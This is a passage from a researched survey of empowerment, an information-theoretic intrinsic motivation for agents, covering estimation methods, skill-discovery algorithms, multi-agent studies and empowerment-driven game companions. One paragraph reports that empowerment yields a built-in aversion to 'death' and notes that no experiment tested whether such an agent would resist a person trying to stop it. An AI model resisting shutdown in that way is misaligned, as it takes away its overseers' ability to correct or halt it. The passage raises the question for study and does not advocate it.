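*Impoverished Empowerment* (2009), by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, offered one way to reduce the number of sequences an agent must consider. As Salge and colleagues summarise it, the agent first considers all sequences of a moderate length n and keeps only the few that contribute most to its empowerment. It then extends each of these by every possible sequence of n further steps, again keeps the best, and repeats the process to build longer sequences. For example, an agent with five actions that keeps ten of the 3,125 five-step sequences and extends each by five more steps has to examine only 34,375 sequences instead of almost ten million.

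Without noise, the agent keeps at most one sequence for each end state, since duplicates add nothing. A little noise improves the selection because it makes neighbouring outcomes overlap, which favours sequences that lead to clearly different places. In a noiseless world, two sequences that end in neighbouring cells count for as much as two that end far apart. According to Jung and colleagues, the method extends the horizon by more than a factor of ten with a similar amount of computation. However, the result describes only the selected sequences, so the agent misses a tool or an exit that a discarded sequence would have led to a few steps later.

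Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, used a simpler shortcut called sparse sampling. The agent tries a random selection of sequences and counts the different outcomes, since only their number matters in a noise-free world. If a random sequence leads to outcome s with probability p(s), then m random sequences will reach s at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p(s))ᵐ. Adding these probabilities over all outcomes gives the expected count.

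The accuracy depends on how evenly the sequences spread over the outcomes. Suppose there are ten outcomes, so the true E is 3.32 bits. If all ten are equally likely, 50 samples reach about 9.95 of them on average, and the estimate is almost exact. If 91% of the sequences lead to one outcome and 1% to each of the others, 50 samples reach only about 4.6 outcomes, giving an estimate of 2.2 bits. Matching the accuracy of the first case then takes about 500 samples. The method can only underestimate E, and it does so most where valuable outcomes are hard to reach by chance. It works only in discrete worlds without noise.

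Estimating empowerment by random sampling was fast enough for an agent that rebuilds its surroundings. The researchers put the agent in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by Minecraft and gave it an exact model of that world. The empowerment calculation counted only where the agent could end up. The agent changed the blocks in ways that suited its own abilities, and agents with different bodies left recognisably different worlds behind. In a second experiment, with hazards, the agent first secured its survival and then made the world more accessible to itself. Because the sampling is random, agents facing the same challenge adapted to it in different ways, and the researchers found the randomness beneficial in some cases.

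This goes a step further than the pushable box of 2005, because the agent created the opportunities itself. The structures look purposeful, like a beaver's dam, but the agent had no plan for them. It only preferred, at each step, a world in which it could reach more places.

### Continuous positions and speeds

The second obstacle appears when positions and speeds are continuous. If an agent could sense position with unlimited precision in a world without noise, every action sequence, however slight its effect, would produce a distinct reading. E would then be the same in every state, or infinite if the actions were continuous too. Any useful calculation therefore has to assume some noise or some limit on how finely the agent can sense.

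The simplest way to handle continuous readings is to sort them into bins, as in the pole-balancing experiment, but the bin boundaries can make equivalent positions look different. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with positions rounded to whole numbers. From 1.5 it can move to 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it appears to have 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0 it can move to 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it appears to have none, even though the line is the same everywhere. Very small bins do not help either, because each action then leads to its own bin and empowerment looks the same at every position.

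Jung and colleagues replaced the bins with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of next states for each action sequence. The computer draws random states from each distribution and checks how likely each one would have been under every other sequence. The more the distributions overlap, the less the agent can tell the effects of different sequences apart, and the lower E is. These comparisons supply the quantities that the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs. With 125 sequences and 200 samples from each, a single state takes about 3.1 million comparisons, and doubling the number of sequences quadruples that number.

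They tested the method on three simulated machines, with the greedy rule choosing the actions:

- The first was a pendulum hanging from a motor too weak to lift it directly. The agent, looking three steps ahead, swung it back and forth to gather energy, raised it and kept it upright. The path was nearly the same as the one an optimal controller took with the explicit goal of getting upright quickly.
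- The second was a bicycle whose rider could lean or turn the handlebars. Once the bicycle tipped more than 12 degrees it counted as fallen, and no action had any further effect. The agent kept it up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. Many of the failures began in positions from which no rider could have recovered.
- The third was the acrobot, two linked rods that resemble a gymnast on a high bar and have a motor only at the hips. The agent swung it up into a handstand and held it there.

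The acrobot's first two actions, full force in either direction, were too coarse to hold a handstand, so the researchers added a third, a ready-made balancing controller that works only very close to that position. Empowerment led the agent to the handstand and to the use of this controller, but the agent did not have to discover how to balance.

In a further experiment, the agent did not know the physics and had to learn to predict the pendulum's movements from its own experience. Uncertain predictions raised an action's score, so the agent tried actions whose effects it could not yet predict well. It settled into balancing the pendulum after three episodes of 500 steps. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called RMAX, which received an explicit reward, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states, and then performed somewhat better on that reward. The difference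 in speed is partly due to the learning methods, because the empowerment agent's method generalises from a few observations, while RMAX had to visit the cells of its grid one by one. The researchers could not give RMAX the same method, because the reward was flat everywhere except near the goal and the method would have predicted the same flat reward everywhere.

All this was too slow for a robot that has to act in real time. Salge, Glackin and Polani therefore developed a faster approximation, which Salge and colleagues explain in their review. It assumes that, near the present state, the reading S depends linearly on the action A, with Gaussian noise Z:

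S = TA + Z

The matrix T describes how strongly each part of the action moves each part of the reading. Unlimited actions would overwhelm any noise, so the method also sets a limit P on their average power. A standard matrix calculation then splits the problem into independent channels with gains σᵢ, and

E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢPᵢ)

where the maximum is over ways of dividing the power P among the channels. The agent spends its power on the channel with the highest gain first and spreads it to others when the return diminishes. Most of the computing time goes into one matrix decomposition, which is small if the robot has few sensors and motors. But a linear model blurs sudden changes in what the agent can do, such as coming within reach of a box, and these are the changes that empowerment is particularly good at detecting.

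The limit P also affects which states have the highest empowerment. Suppose one state has a single channel with a gain of 9 and another has two channels with gains of 3 each. At P = 0.1 the first has 0.46 bits and the second 0.20, but at P = 10 the first has 3.25 bits and the second 4. The same reversal occurs in the pendulum. With a weak motor the agent swings it up and balances it, but with a strong one it may leave the pendulum hanging at the bottom, because it can reach everything from there. The upright position is therefore a goal only relative to the agent's strength, since it gives a weak agent the most options.

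### Three hypotheses and their evidence

By 2013 researchers had produced successful demonstrations of empowerment and made several claims about what they meant. Salge and colleagues sorted these claims into three hypotheses.

The behavioural hypothesis holds that evolution has produced organisms that, in the absence of specific goals, behave as if they maximised their empowerment. The reviewers do not make the stronger claim that animals actually compute empowerment. They suggest testing the hypothesis by predicting animal behaviour from empowerment, or by checking whether the situations that people prefer have high empowerment.

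According to the evolutionary hypothesis, natural evolution raises the empowerment of organisms. Senses and limbs use energy, so an organism should lose those that do not work together, such as the eyes of a fish that lives in the dark. According to the AI hypothesis, empowerment gives artificial agents a motivation that helps with many different goals, without a designer having to specify any of them.

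The review states that neither it nor the other work on empowerment was yet a conclusive argument for any of the three hypotheses, and that they may be too general to test until someone applies them to a particular case. The simulations bear most directly on the AI hypothesis, since they show an agent doing what an engineer would have wanted. They provide little support for the two biological hypotheses, because a simulated pendulum that balances itself is not evidence about what an animal does.

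The main evidence for the evolutionary hypothesis came from work on sensors. In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues repeated their earlier experiment, moving the starting cell one cell further from the signal source each time. The best sensors registered displacement at distances up to 11 cells and only direction from 12 cells on. Direction sensors had already appeared in populations closer to the source but had scored lower. The researchers saw this abrupt switch as a possible model of how one general principle could produce very different senses in different habitats. They also predicted that, unless energy costs are substantial, evolution would shape sensors more tightly than limbs, because an agent can choose its actions but not the signals it receives. However, the program selected for empowerment directly, as it had in 2005.

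It was also unclear why looking a few steps ahead should work. In a 2008 study of networks and box-pushing worlds, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv found that states with high empowerment tended to be central, meaning few steps from all other states. An agent in a central state is well placed to reach a goal chosen later at random. But the correlation broke down when the box was beyond the agent's horizon, and Salge and colleagues list the kinds of world in which the correlation holds as an open question.

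The Hertfordshire group had also begun to study several agents in one world. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv placed agents on a grid and gave them sensors for the density of other agents in each direction. An isolated agent's sensor readings do not change, and an agent in a crowd cannot move. Agents that evolved to maximise their own empowerment formed structured groups between these extremes. In other settings, one agent could increase its empowerment only by reducing another's.

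The review counts the link between zero empowerment and death in favour of the behavioural hypothesis, because it provides "a natural drive for death aversion". Jung and colleagues similarly described their tasks as problems of staying "alive", and death aversion kept the bicycle from falling without a separate penalty for a fall. This is an advantage for a biological theory or for a robot that should not get stuck. None of the experiments included a person who might want to stop the agent, so researchers did not have to consider whether it would resist.

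### Curiosity and predictive information

Other groups were looking for general drives at the same time. Jürgen Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity, which dates from 1991, rewards an agent for finding things that it can learn to predict, so the agent gains little from surroundings that are fully predictable or purely random. By contrast, Salge and colleagues write that an agent driven by empowerment is satisfied in a state of high empowerment even if it knows little about the rest of the world. They regard the two drives as complementary because curiosity can supply the model of the world that empowerment needs.

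Predictive information, the mutual information between a system's past and its future, is more closely related to empowerment. It is high when a robot's sensor readings vary a great deal but follow predictably from earlier ones. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors*, used a version of it to drive simulated robots, including a humanoid. Small neural networks controlled the robots, starting with no knowledge of the body and adjusting their own connections as the robots moved. The humanoid developed a wide variety of coordinated movements that depended on its physics and its surroundings.

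Both quantities are forms of mutual information, but predictive information describes what the system does, whereas empowerment describes what the agent could do. An agent balancing a pole almost motionless has high empowerment, but its nearly constant sensor readings carry hardly any predictive information. Martius and colleagues could adjust their controllers continuously from the sensor readings, while an empowerment-driven agent needs a model that predicts the results of actions it has not taken. Predictive information was therefore more convenient for a robot that had to start moving without knowing anything about itself, and empowerment is better suited to an agent that has a model and needs to know where to go.

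### Evidence from people

The behavioural hypothesis also applies to people, who can report their preferences and play games under controlled conditions. In 2014 Salge and colleagues cited some early support from a control task, in which participants associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when empowerment was high. This is consistent with people preferring to be in control, but low empowerment also makes a control task harder, which would be frustrating by itself.

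Almost a decade later, Brändle, Stocks, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023) reported a much larger test in *Empowerment Contributes to Exploration Behaviour in a Creative Video Game*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They analysed the choices of 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players start with four elements and combine things to create up to 720 objects. The main rival explanation was uncertainty, meaning that players prefer to try things they have seldom used. Players who seek empowerment would instead try to make objects they expect to be useful in many further combinations.

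The researchers found that players pursued successful combinations but also favoured objects that would let them create more objects. This preference disappeared in a variant of the game without recognisable meanings, where players could not use their knowledge of the world to guess which objects would be productive. People therefore seem to estimate their future options from general knowledge, without trying every sequence of actions. This partly answers the objection that empowerment requires too much computation for a living creature.

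The study supports a weaker claim than the hypothesis of 2013. Its measure estimates how many further objects an object could help to make. That resembles E in a noise-free world, but it is not the capacity of a channel from a player's actions to their senses. Creating new objects is also the goal of the game, so a player who only wanted to complete the collection would choose productive objects too. The choices alone therefore cannot show that people value options for their own sake.

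## Neural-network estimates and learned skills, from 2015

In 2015, empowerment was taken up at Google DeepMind, a London laboratory whose researchers combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks. A deep neural network passes its input through layers of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the connections between them until the output improves. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) wanted agents that could keep learning where external rewards are rare or missing, so they used empowerment, E, as an internal reward. They thank Daniel Polani of the Hertfordshire group for his guidance, which connects their paper directly to the 2005 work.

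The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm goes through every action sequence and every possible outcome. If an agent sees its world as a black-and-white picture of 20 × 20 pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible pictures, far more than any computer could list. Mohamed and Rezende therefore maximised a variational lower bound on empowerment, a quantity that never exceeds the exact value and is easier to compute.

### Guessing the actions from the outcome

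Because mutual information is symmetric, one can ask how much the outcome S′ reveals about the action sequence A:

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A|S′)

The first term is the entropy of the agent's choices, which is easy to compute because the agent makes them. The second is the uncertainty about those choices that remains for someone who sees only where the agent ended up:

H(A|S′) = −mean[ log p(a|s′) ]

Here p(a|s′) is the probability that the agent took sequence a, given that it arrived at s′. The mean is over sequences drawn from p(a) and the outcomes that follow them. Calculating p(a|s′) exactly is as hard as the original problem, because it depends on how likely every other sequence was to lead to s′.

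The way out is to replace p(a|s′) with a guess, q(a|s′), which a neural network produces. The error this introduces always has the same sign. For any q,

mean[ log p(a|s′) ] − mean[ log q(a|s′) ] = mean[ KL(p‖q) ] ≥ 0

KL(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Substituting q for p can therefore only lower the result:

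I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + mean[ log q(a|s′) ]

Mohamed and Rezende took this bound from earlier work by David Barber and Felix Agakov. Its advantage is that it doesn't require knowing the world's transition probabilities. The agent tries some action sequences, records where they lead, and checks how much probability the network gave to the sequence it actually took.

In the noisy channel from the first section, with two actions and an error rate of one in ten, H(A) is 1 bit and E is 0.53 bits. If q gives the matching action its correct probability of 0.9, the bound is also 0.53 bits. If q is overconfident and gives it 0.99, the bound falls to 0.32 bits. If q has learned nothing and gives both actions 0.5, the bound is zero, even though the agent's influence on the world is the same in all three cases.

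### What replaced the exact calculation

Mohamed and Rezende alternate between improving q and improving the distribution p(a). Improving q is ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. Each example comes from the agent's own past and consists of a starting state, a final state and the actions in between. The network predicts the actions one at a time, so the computation grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially.

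For a fixed q, the best distribution over sequences has a simple form. Let u(a) be the mean of log q(a|s′) over the outcomes of sequence a. Then

p(a) = exp(u(a)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(u(a)), and E ≈ log Z

In the earlier example of 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same outcome, an agent starts by choosing uniformly. The remaining action can be identified with certainty from its outcome, so its q is 1. The common outcome could have come from any of the other 99 actions, so each of those has a q of 1/99. The sum Z is 1 + 99 × 1/99 = 2, and log₂ 2 gives the correct value of 1 bit.

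With millions of sequences, even this sum takes too long to compute, so another network learns to approximate p(a) together with a single number for each state that replaces log Z. After training, the agent estimates E by passing its current view through the network once. Mohamed and Rezende also had to cap the entropy of the action distribution, because otherwise the maximisation can diverge. With bell-shaped distributions, for example, the variance can grow without limit.

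### Lava, keys and a predator

All the experiments used a horizon of five steps and no external reward. To check the bound, Mohamed and Rezende chose floor plans with at most 400 states, few enough for the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to compute empowerment exactly, and gave their system only 20 × 20 pixel images. Both methods found the highest empowerment at the centre of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors of a two-room plan. In the two-room plan, the correlation between exact and estimated values was 1.00, with an R² of 0.90. The estimates ranked positions almost perfectly but were somewhat off in size. An agent choosing where to go mainly needs the ranking.

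The other worlds had too many states to calculate empowerment exactly. The estimates reproduced the pattern found at Hertfordshire, first with a fixed box and then with pushable ones. In a world with a locked door, empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. In another world, a maze filled with lava, which sent the agent back to the start if the lava reached it. The agent walled off a corridor with bricks and stayed safe behind them. In a three-dimensional physics simulation, the agent learned to keep away from a predator.

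Mohamed and Rezende present learning from pixels as a way to avoid having the designer choose what the agent senses, a choice that had decided the outcome of the 2005 box experiment. Learning from pixels removes only part of that choice, because whoever sets up the picture still determines which objects appear in it. The worlds were also small, and one reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, summed up the experiments in published comments as "we tried it on some toy problems and it seemed to work ok". The criticism has some force, because Mohamed and Rezende compared their bound with exact values only in the static rooms, so how close the bound was in the lava and predator worlds remained unknown.

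### An estimator for robots

The agents in these rooms chose among a handful of moves, but a robot arm applies continuous forces. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), at the Technical University of Munich, estimated empowerment for continuous actions in *Efficient Empowerment*. They assumed that neural networks could predict the next state as a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread depend on the action. A formula then gives the divergence between two such distributions, without the millions of random samples that earlier methods used. To find the average effect of all actions, they passed the mean and variance of the action distribution through the network once. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum with known physics, and empowerment was again highest when the pendulum was upright and at rest.

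Two years later Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), at Volkswagen's AI research laboratory, adopted the variational bound in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*. Mohamed and Rezende had avoided a model of the world because accurate models are hard to learn. Karl and colleagues learned a differentiable one from raw sensor data, so they could calculate how a slight change in an action would change the outcome and, in turn, q's guess. This let them improve p(a) and q together. Karl and colleagues argued that Mohamed and Rezende needed the cap on entropy because, without a model, optimising the action distribution amounts to making it as random as possible. With a model, actions that q cannot recognise lower the score, which limits the randomness.

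They also trained a separate policy to maximise the total estimated empowerment over many steps. Unlike the greedy rule, this policy can go through a few steps of low empowerment to reach a better state. A pendulum, for example, needs high speed on the way up and low speed at the top. All the compute-intensive estimation happens during training. Afterwards the policy only turns the current state into an action, which takes a short, fixed time, as real-time control requires.

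### A label in place of an action sequence

The next step changed what the agent was choosing between. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, also at DeepMind, replaced action sequences with options, a term in reinforcement learning for a policy together with a rule for stopping. The agent draws a label z at random and passes it to its policy network, which then chooses every action in the light of both the current state and the label. When the option ends, a second network q sees the starting and final states and has to guess the label. The bound keeps its form:

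I(Z; S′) ≥ H(Z) + mean[ log q(z|s′) ]

To train the policy, Gregor and colleagues turned the bound into a reward at the end of each option:

r = log q(z|s′) − log p(z)

One experiment used 30 equally likely option labels on a noisy grid. The reward is log 30, about 3.4 nats or 4.9 bits, if q identifies the label with certainty, zero if q does no better than chance, and strongly negative if q is confidently wrong. An option therefore earns reward by ending where the others seldom end. After training, the 30 options led to 30 different small areas of the grid.

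The formula is almost the same as before, but maximising the mutual information now creates behaviours as well as scoring the agent's situation. The world determines the consequences of an action sequence, so the 2015 method could only measure how well those consequences can be told apart, whereas a label has no consequences until training gives it some. This approach began skill discovery, in which an agent acquires distinguishable behaviours without any task reward. *IR-VIC* (2019), a later paper on the same kind of method, describes Variational Intrinsic Control as informally maximising the agent's empowerment.

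The quantity is still an estimate of empowerment, but it reflects what the agent has learned to do instead of what its body and the world would allow. Gregor and colleagues defend this change by arguing that an outcome an agent could reach in principle is of no use to it if it cannot learn how. They think an agent should head for states where it expects to have the most control after learning. Klyubin and colleagues had instead removed the controller and measured the empowerment of the "empty shell".

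### Reacting along the way

Options are closed-loop, since each action depends on the current state. Salge and colleagues had expected this to make little difference in most scenarios, but Gregor and colleagues built a world where it makes a large difference. A narrow corridor opens onto a square with two kinds of cell, which alternate as on a chessboard. Only left and right moves are safe on one kind, and only up and down moves on the other. A wrong move sends the agent back to a corner, where it is stuck for a long time. Moves also fail at random, so an agent that commits to a sequence of moves in advance soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on and gets stuck in the corner. An agent that checks its state before each move can cross safely.

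They calculated exact open-loop empowerment for horizons of one to six steps. It was small inside the square and shrank as the horizon grew, so an agent maximizing it would stay in the corridor. With closed-loop options, the number of cells the agent can reliably reach grows quadratically with the option's length, so the open square becomes the better place. They point out that people drive through cities safely, although a driver who fixed every movement in advance would crash.

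They also compared the two kinds of option on grids where the environment pushes the agent in random directions. The table gives the effective number of states the agent can reach.

| World | Steps | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, width 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open grid, width 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, width 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, width 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

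All these values come from trained networks, so part of the difference may reflect how well each version trained. But the tenfold gap in the largest world is hard to explain by differences in training alone, especially since the exact calculation in the chessboard world also shows a difference in the same direction.

The method with explicit labels was hard to train. It worked with a few options and linear functions, but when Gregor and colleagues switched to neural networks, it failed until they alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and training the reward with the policy fixed. With a continuous range of labels, only some runs succeeded. They therefore devised a second algorithm without labels, in which q predicts each action from the final observation. Any experience, even from random actions, can be used to train this version of q.

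The second algorithm reached about 403 states in a noise-free world of four rooms. On a 6 × 6 grid with three pushable blocks it reached about 1,200, because the agent learned to rearrange the blocks. In another test the agent saw pairs of handwritten digits and could change which digits appeared, but the handwriting varied at random. Although there were 60,000² possible images, the agent learned to ignore the variation it could not influence and reached 99.5 of the 100 states it could control.

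### Diversity without a reward

The method that made skill discovery widely known came from researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Google Brain. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, draw a skill label at the start of each episode, keep it to the end and train a network to guess it. As *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) explains the difference, Variational Intrinsic Control relates the label to the final state only, whereas the newer method relates it to every state on the way. The agent thus receives a reward at each step. The full objective, with A now a single action, is

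I(S; Z) + H(A|S) − I(A; Z|S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S, Z)

The right-hand side is larger when there are many skills, when the skill is easy to infer from the state, and when each skill otherwise acts as randomly as possible. The randomness matters because two skills can be distinguishable while differing only slightly. If both act randomly, they have to stay well apart to remain distinguishable, which spreads them over the available states. The skill is inferred from states rather than actions for a reason Klyubin and colleagues had taken from Gibson: an outside observer can't tell how hard a robot arm grips a cup if the cup doesn't move.

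Eysenbach and colleagues also kept all skills equally likely throughout training. When they let the program learn the probabilities, as Variational Intrinsic Control allows, the better skills came up more often, received more training and improved, while the rest stagnated. Out of 50 skills, the effective number fell by a factor of about ten. Gregor and colleagues had fixed the probabilities in their experiment with 30 labels, so this problem affects only the version of their method that learns them.

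The tests used standard simulated robots. A two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to hop, balance and dive. Some of the hopper's skills scored at least 1,000 on the usual benchmark for moving forwards, where algorithms trained for that task typically score 1,000 to 3,000. The four-legged ant did worse. It walked only in curves, so its skills scored below the roughly 1,000 points that an ant gets for doing nothing.

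Choosing the best of 50 skills still requires a reward, but much less of it. A controller that picked a new skill every few steps learned to take the cheetah over hurdles and the ant round a series of waypoints, where standard algorithms performed poorly. The ant did better still when the researchers gave the guessing network only the ant's centre of mass. This small piece of human guidance determined which differences between skills counted, much as the choice of sensor had in 2005.

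Eysenbach and colleagues say that their objective can be read as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are its skills. They cite Mohamed and Rezende, and Jung and colleagues, but neither of the 2005 papers. Their method descends from earlier empowerment research but has a different purpose. It doesn't map which places are good or bad, and fixing the probabilities of the skill labels removes the maximum over p(a) from the definition. With 50 equally likely skills, the mutual information also can't exceed log₂ 50, about 5.6 bits, no matter how much the agent could do in its environment. Their interest was practical, since researchers could easily train an agent in advance and leave the harder part, a reward that often depends on human feedback, for later.

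### A loose bound and unexplored places

An estimate of empowerment can be low because the agent has little influence or because q poorly approximates the true distribution. The estimate alone does not distinguish between these causes, as the example of the noisy channel with an overconfident q showed. Karl and colleagues noted in 2017 that the gap between the estimate and the true value equals the average divergence between q and the true distribution, so a more flexible network can narrow it. But measuring the gap requires the true distribution, which q was introduced to avoid computing.

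Errors of this kind do the most harm in unfamiliar states. Gregor and colleagues describe an agent reaching a new state that could be the end of a valuable new option. Because q has not been trained on that state, it probably predicts the wrong label, so the agent receives a low reward and learns to stay away. Their explicit-label algorithm represented the options in familiar regions well but seemed unable to expand into new ones. Their second algorithm addresses this by training q on random exploration, which helps only where random movement reaches new states.

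On the other hand, pursuing empowerment might itself lead an agent to explore, because it needs to predict its future readings to control them. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tested this in small grid worlds that give a single reward at the end. They trained two networks to predict the next sensor reading and gave only one of them the agent's action. The agent's internal reward was the difference between the networks' errors, which indicates how much the action affects the next reading. They compared this agent with one rewarded for novelty and one with no internal reward. The table gives the number of frames, in millions, that each agent needed to solve the task, averaged over ten runs.

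| Task | Baseline | Novelty | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms in a row | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Key and locked door | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Key, corridor and ball | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The empowerment reward helped greatly in the first task, though only half as much as novelty. It made no significant difference in the second task and was the fastest by a small margin in the third. These results depend on several assumptions that connect the difference in errors to E. They support the claim that empowerment can help exploration, but not that an agent can do without curiosity, which Salge and colleagues had considered the natural complement of empowerment.

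### Plasticity and groups

Recent work has returned to the theory. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, mostly at Google DeepMind, ask how the influence of an agent on its surroundings relates to their influence on the agent. They start from a closed-loop definition of empowerment that Capdepuy had proposed. It replaces mutual information with directed information, which counts only influence that runs forwards in time:

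I(A→O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the information that the actions so far give about observation Oᵢ beyond what earlier observations gave. In the earlier example of the gust on a line, the first step contributes 0 bits and the second contributes 1 bit, so the total is 1 bit, which matches the closed-loop value.

In this framework, an agent is any rule that turns a history of actions and observations into a next action, and an environment is any rule that turns such a history into a next observation. Swapping actions and observations therefore turns an agent into an environment and vice versa. Abel and colleagues use the term plasticity for the agent's counterpart to empowerment, which is the information that flows from its observations to its later actions. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. To measure plasticity over any stretch of an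 agent's life, they generalise directed information so that the actions and observations can come from different periods.

They also prove that the two flows add up to the total information that actions and observations share, and that plasticity and empowerment can conflict. If an agent always repeats its last observation as its next action, its observations completely determine its behaviour, but after the first step its actions add no information beyond what earlier observations already provided. An agent that acts at random has no plasticity but may have a great deal of influence.

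Abel and colleagues want to understand agency itself. They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. Even an ordinary thermostat meets this condition, since it responds to the temperature and also changes it. They also suggest that engineers should keep both properties in mind, which connects the theory to the practical problem that neural networks often lose their ability to learn as training goes on.

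Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, ask what happens when many agents seek empowerment in the same world. They build on a method that Tiomkin, Polani and others published in 2024, which treats actions as small disturbances to a system's natural motion and so arrives at a linear channel with Gaussian noise. Shah and colleagues do without neural networks and add the other agents to the noise. In one dimension, the earlier expression ½ log₂(1 + σP) becomes

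E = ½ log₂(1 + σP / (1 + J))

where J is the strength of the interference relative to the sensor noise. With σP = 15, an undisturbed agent has 2 bits, and interference of J = 4 reduces this to 1 bit. Each agent's best way of spreading its power depends on what the others do, so the program updates the agents in turn until none can gain by changing alone.

Their simplest experiment has two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent controls and senses only its own pendulum. If one motor is much stronger, its agent usually gets its pendulum upright and holds the other down, gaining empowerment while the other agent loses it. If the motors are similar, both pendulums can stand up together, but each agent generally has less empowerment than a dominant one would. Shah and colleagues then had one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. The agent receiving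 help raised its pendulum with motors too weak to do so alone.

They repeated the comparison in a simulated flock of 125 agents that tend to align with their neighbours. Without empowerment, the flock soon moves in one direction, and each agent's control over its own heading declines. Agents that maximise their own empowerment resist this and sort themselves into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 where one agent leads and the rest serve it, the followers give up their own freedom of direction and line up with one another so that the leader can move against them.

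Shah and colleagues say their interest comes partly from the spread of autonomous agents, including teams of robots and groups of language models, which pursue separate goals and produce results that nobody designed. They also want to explain animal flocks by what each member gains instead of by fixed rules of movement. They suggest that a highly empowered group may be easy to steer towards a goal that someone sets later, which extends the 2008 argument for keeping a pole upright to groups. They have not yet tested this, and they leave combining empowerment with task rewards to future work.

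## From a robot's own options to a person's, from 2016

In most of the work so far, an agent computed empowerment, E, for itself, but the definition does not require this. A machine that can predict how a person's actions affect what that person later senses can compute the person's E, called human empowerment, and choose its own actions to raise it. Salge, Glackin and Polani suggested at a workshop in 2014 that robots could use human empowerment, and researchers first tried it in a turn-based computer game with a small world.

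### A companion in a dungeon

Many games give the player a computer-controlled companion. Programmers usually write its behaviour by hand, so it often fails in situations they did not foresee. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) looked for a single rule that would make a companion useful in many games. The companion had to keep the player able to play, support the player without getting in the way, and preserve itself so it could keep helping.

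Their test game was a small dungeon crawler, in which characters move through rooms and corridors and fight enemies. The player acts first in each round, then the companion, then the enemies. A character can take one step, shoot or do nothing. The companion evaluates each of its actions with a weighted sum:

value = 0.5 E(player) + 0.3 E(companion→player) + 0.2 E(companion)

E(player) and E(companion) are each character's own empowerment. E(companion→player), which Guckelsberger and colleagues call transfer empowerment, is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. It is high wherever the companion can affect what the player senses. All three are calculated two turns ahead, counting only the acting character's turns. For each action it could take, the companion predicts what the enemies will do next and averages over what the player might do. It then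 takes the action with the highest expected value.

When an enemy aimed at the player, the companion shot the enemy, because the player's empowerment would have dropped to zero at death. It did so even if the enemy was no threat to the companion. When the player left through a narrow corridor, the companion followed as long as transfer empowerment had a weight of at least 0.3. If it had considered only its own empowerment, it would have stayed in the middle of the room, because it could move in only two directions in the corridor. The companion tended to stand diagonally next to the player, where it did not block the player's next step.

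The first version also failed in two ways. In many games a character with one health point left acts as well as a healthy one, so losing a point doesn't change E until death is within the horizon. The companion therefore ignored wounds that were not about to become fatal. In a 2017 Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge recalls that the companion even shot the player occasionally, since shooting and not shooting had the same value. The researchers changed the companion's model so that a character's actions fail with a probability equal to the share of health it has lost, so every wound lowers E. For a character that can only stand still or take one step, E is then 1 bit at full health and 0.32 bits at half health.

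The other failure was that the companion avoided the player. Its model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so it kept out of the player's line of fire. Salge told Quanta that it was in effect treating the player as "kind of a psychopath". Guckelsberger and colleagues added a trust rule, which makes the companion disregard any player action that would probably reduce the companion's E to zero. The rule made its behaviour more natural, but the companion would not anticipate an attack by a player who wanted to destroy it.

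In the last scene, enemies threatened both characters at once. If the attack would only wound the player, the companion first escaped its own death, then killed the player's attacker, and finally dealt with the enemy pursuing it. If the player had one health point left, the companion saved the player and died.

The evidence is a handful of staged scenes that the researchers watched and described. No outside players tried the companion, and the researchers found the three weights by experiment and warned that they might not suit another game. The same method can also be used to reduce a person's options. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) reversed it to create enemies that raise their own empowerment and lower the player's.

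### Three channels for three laws

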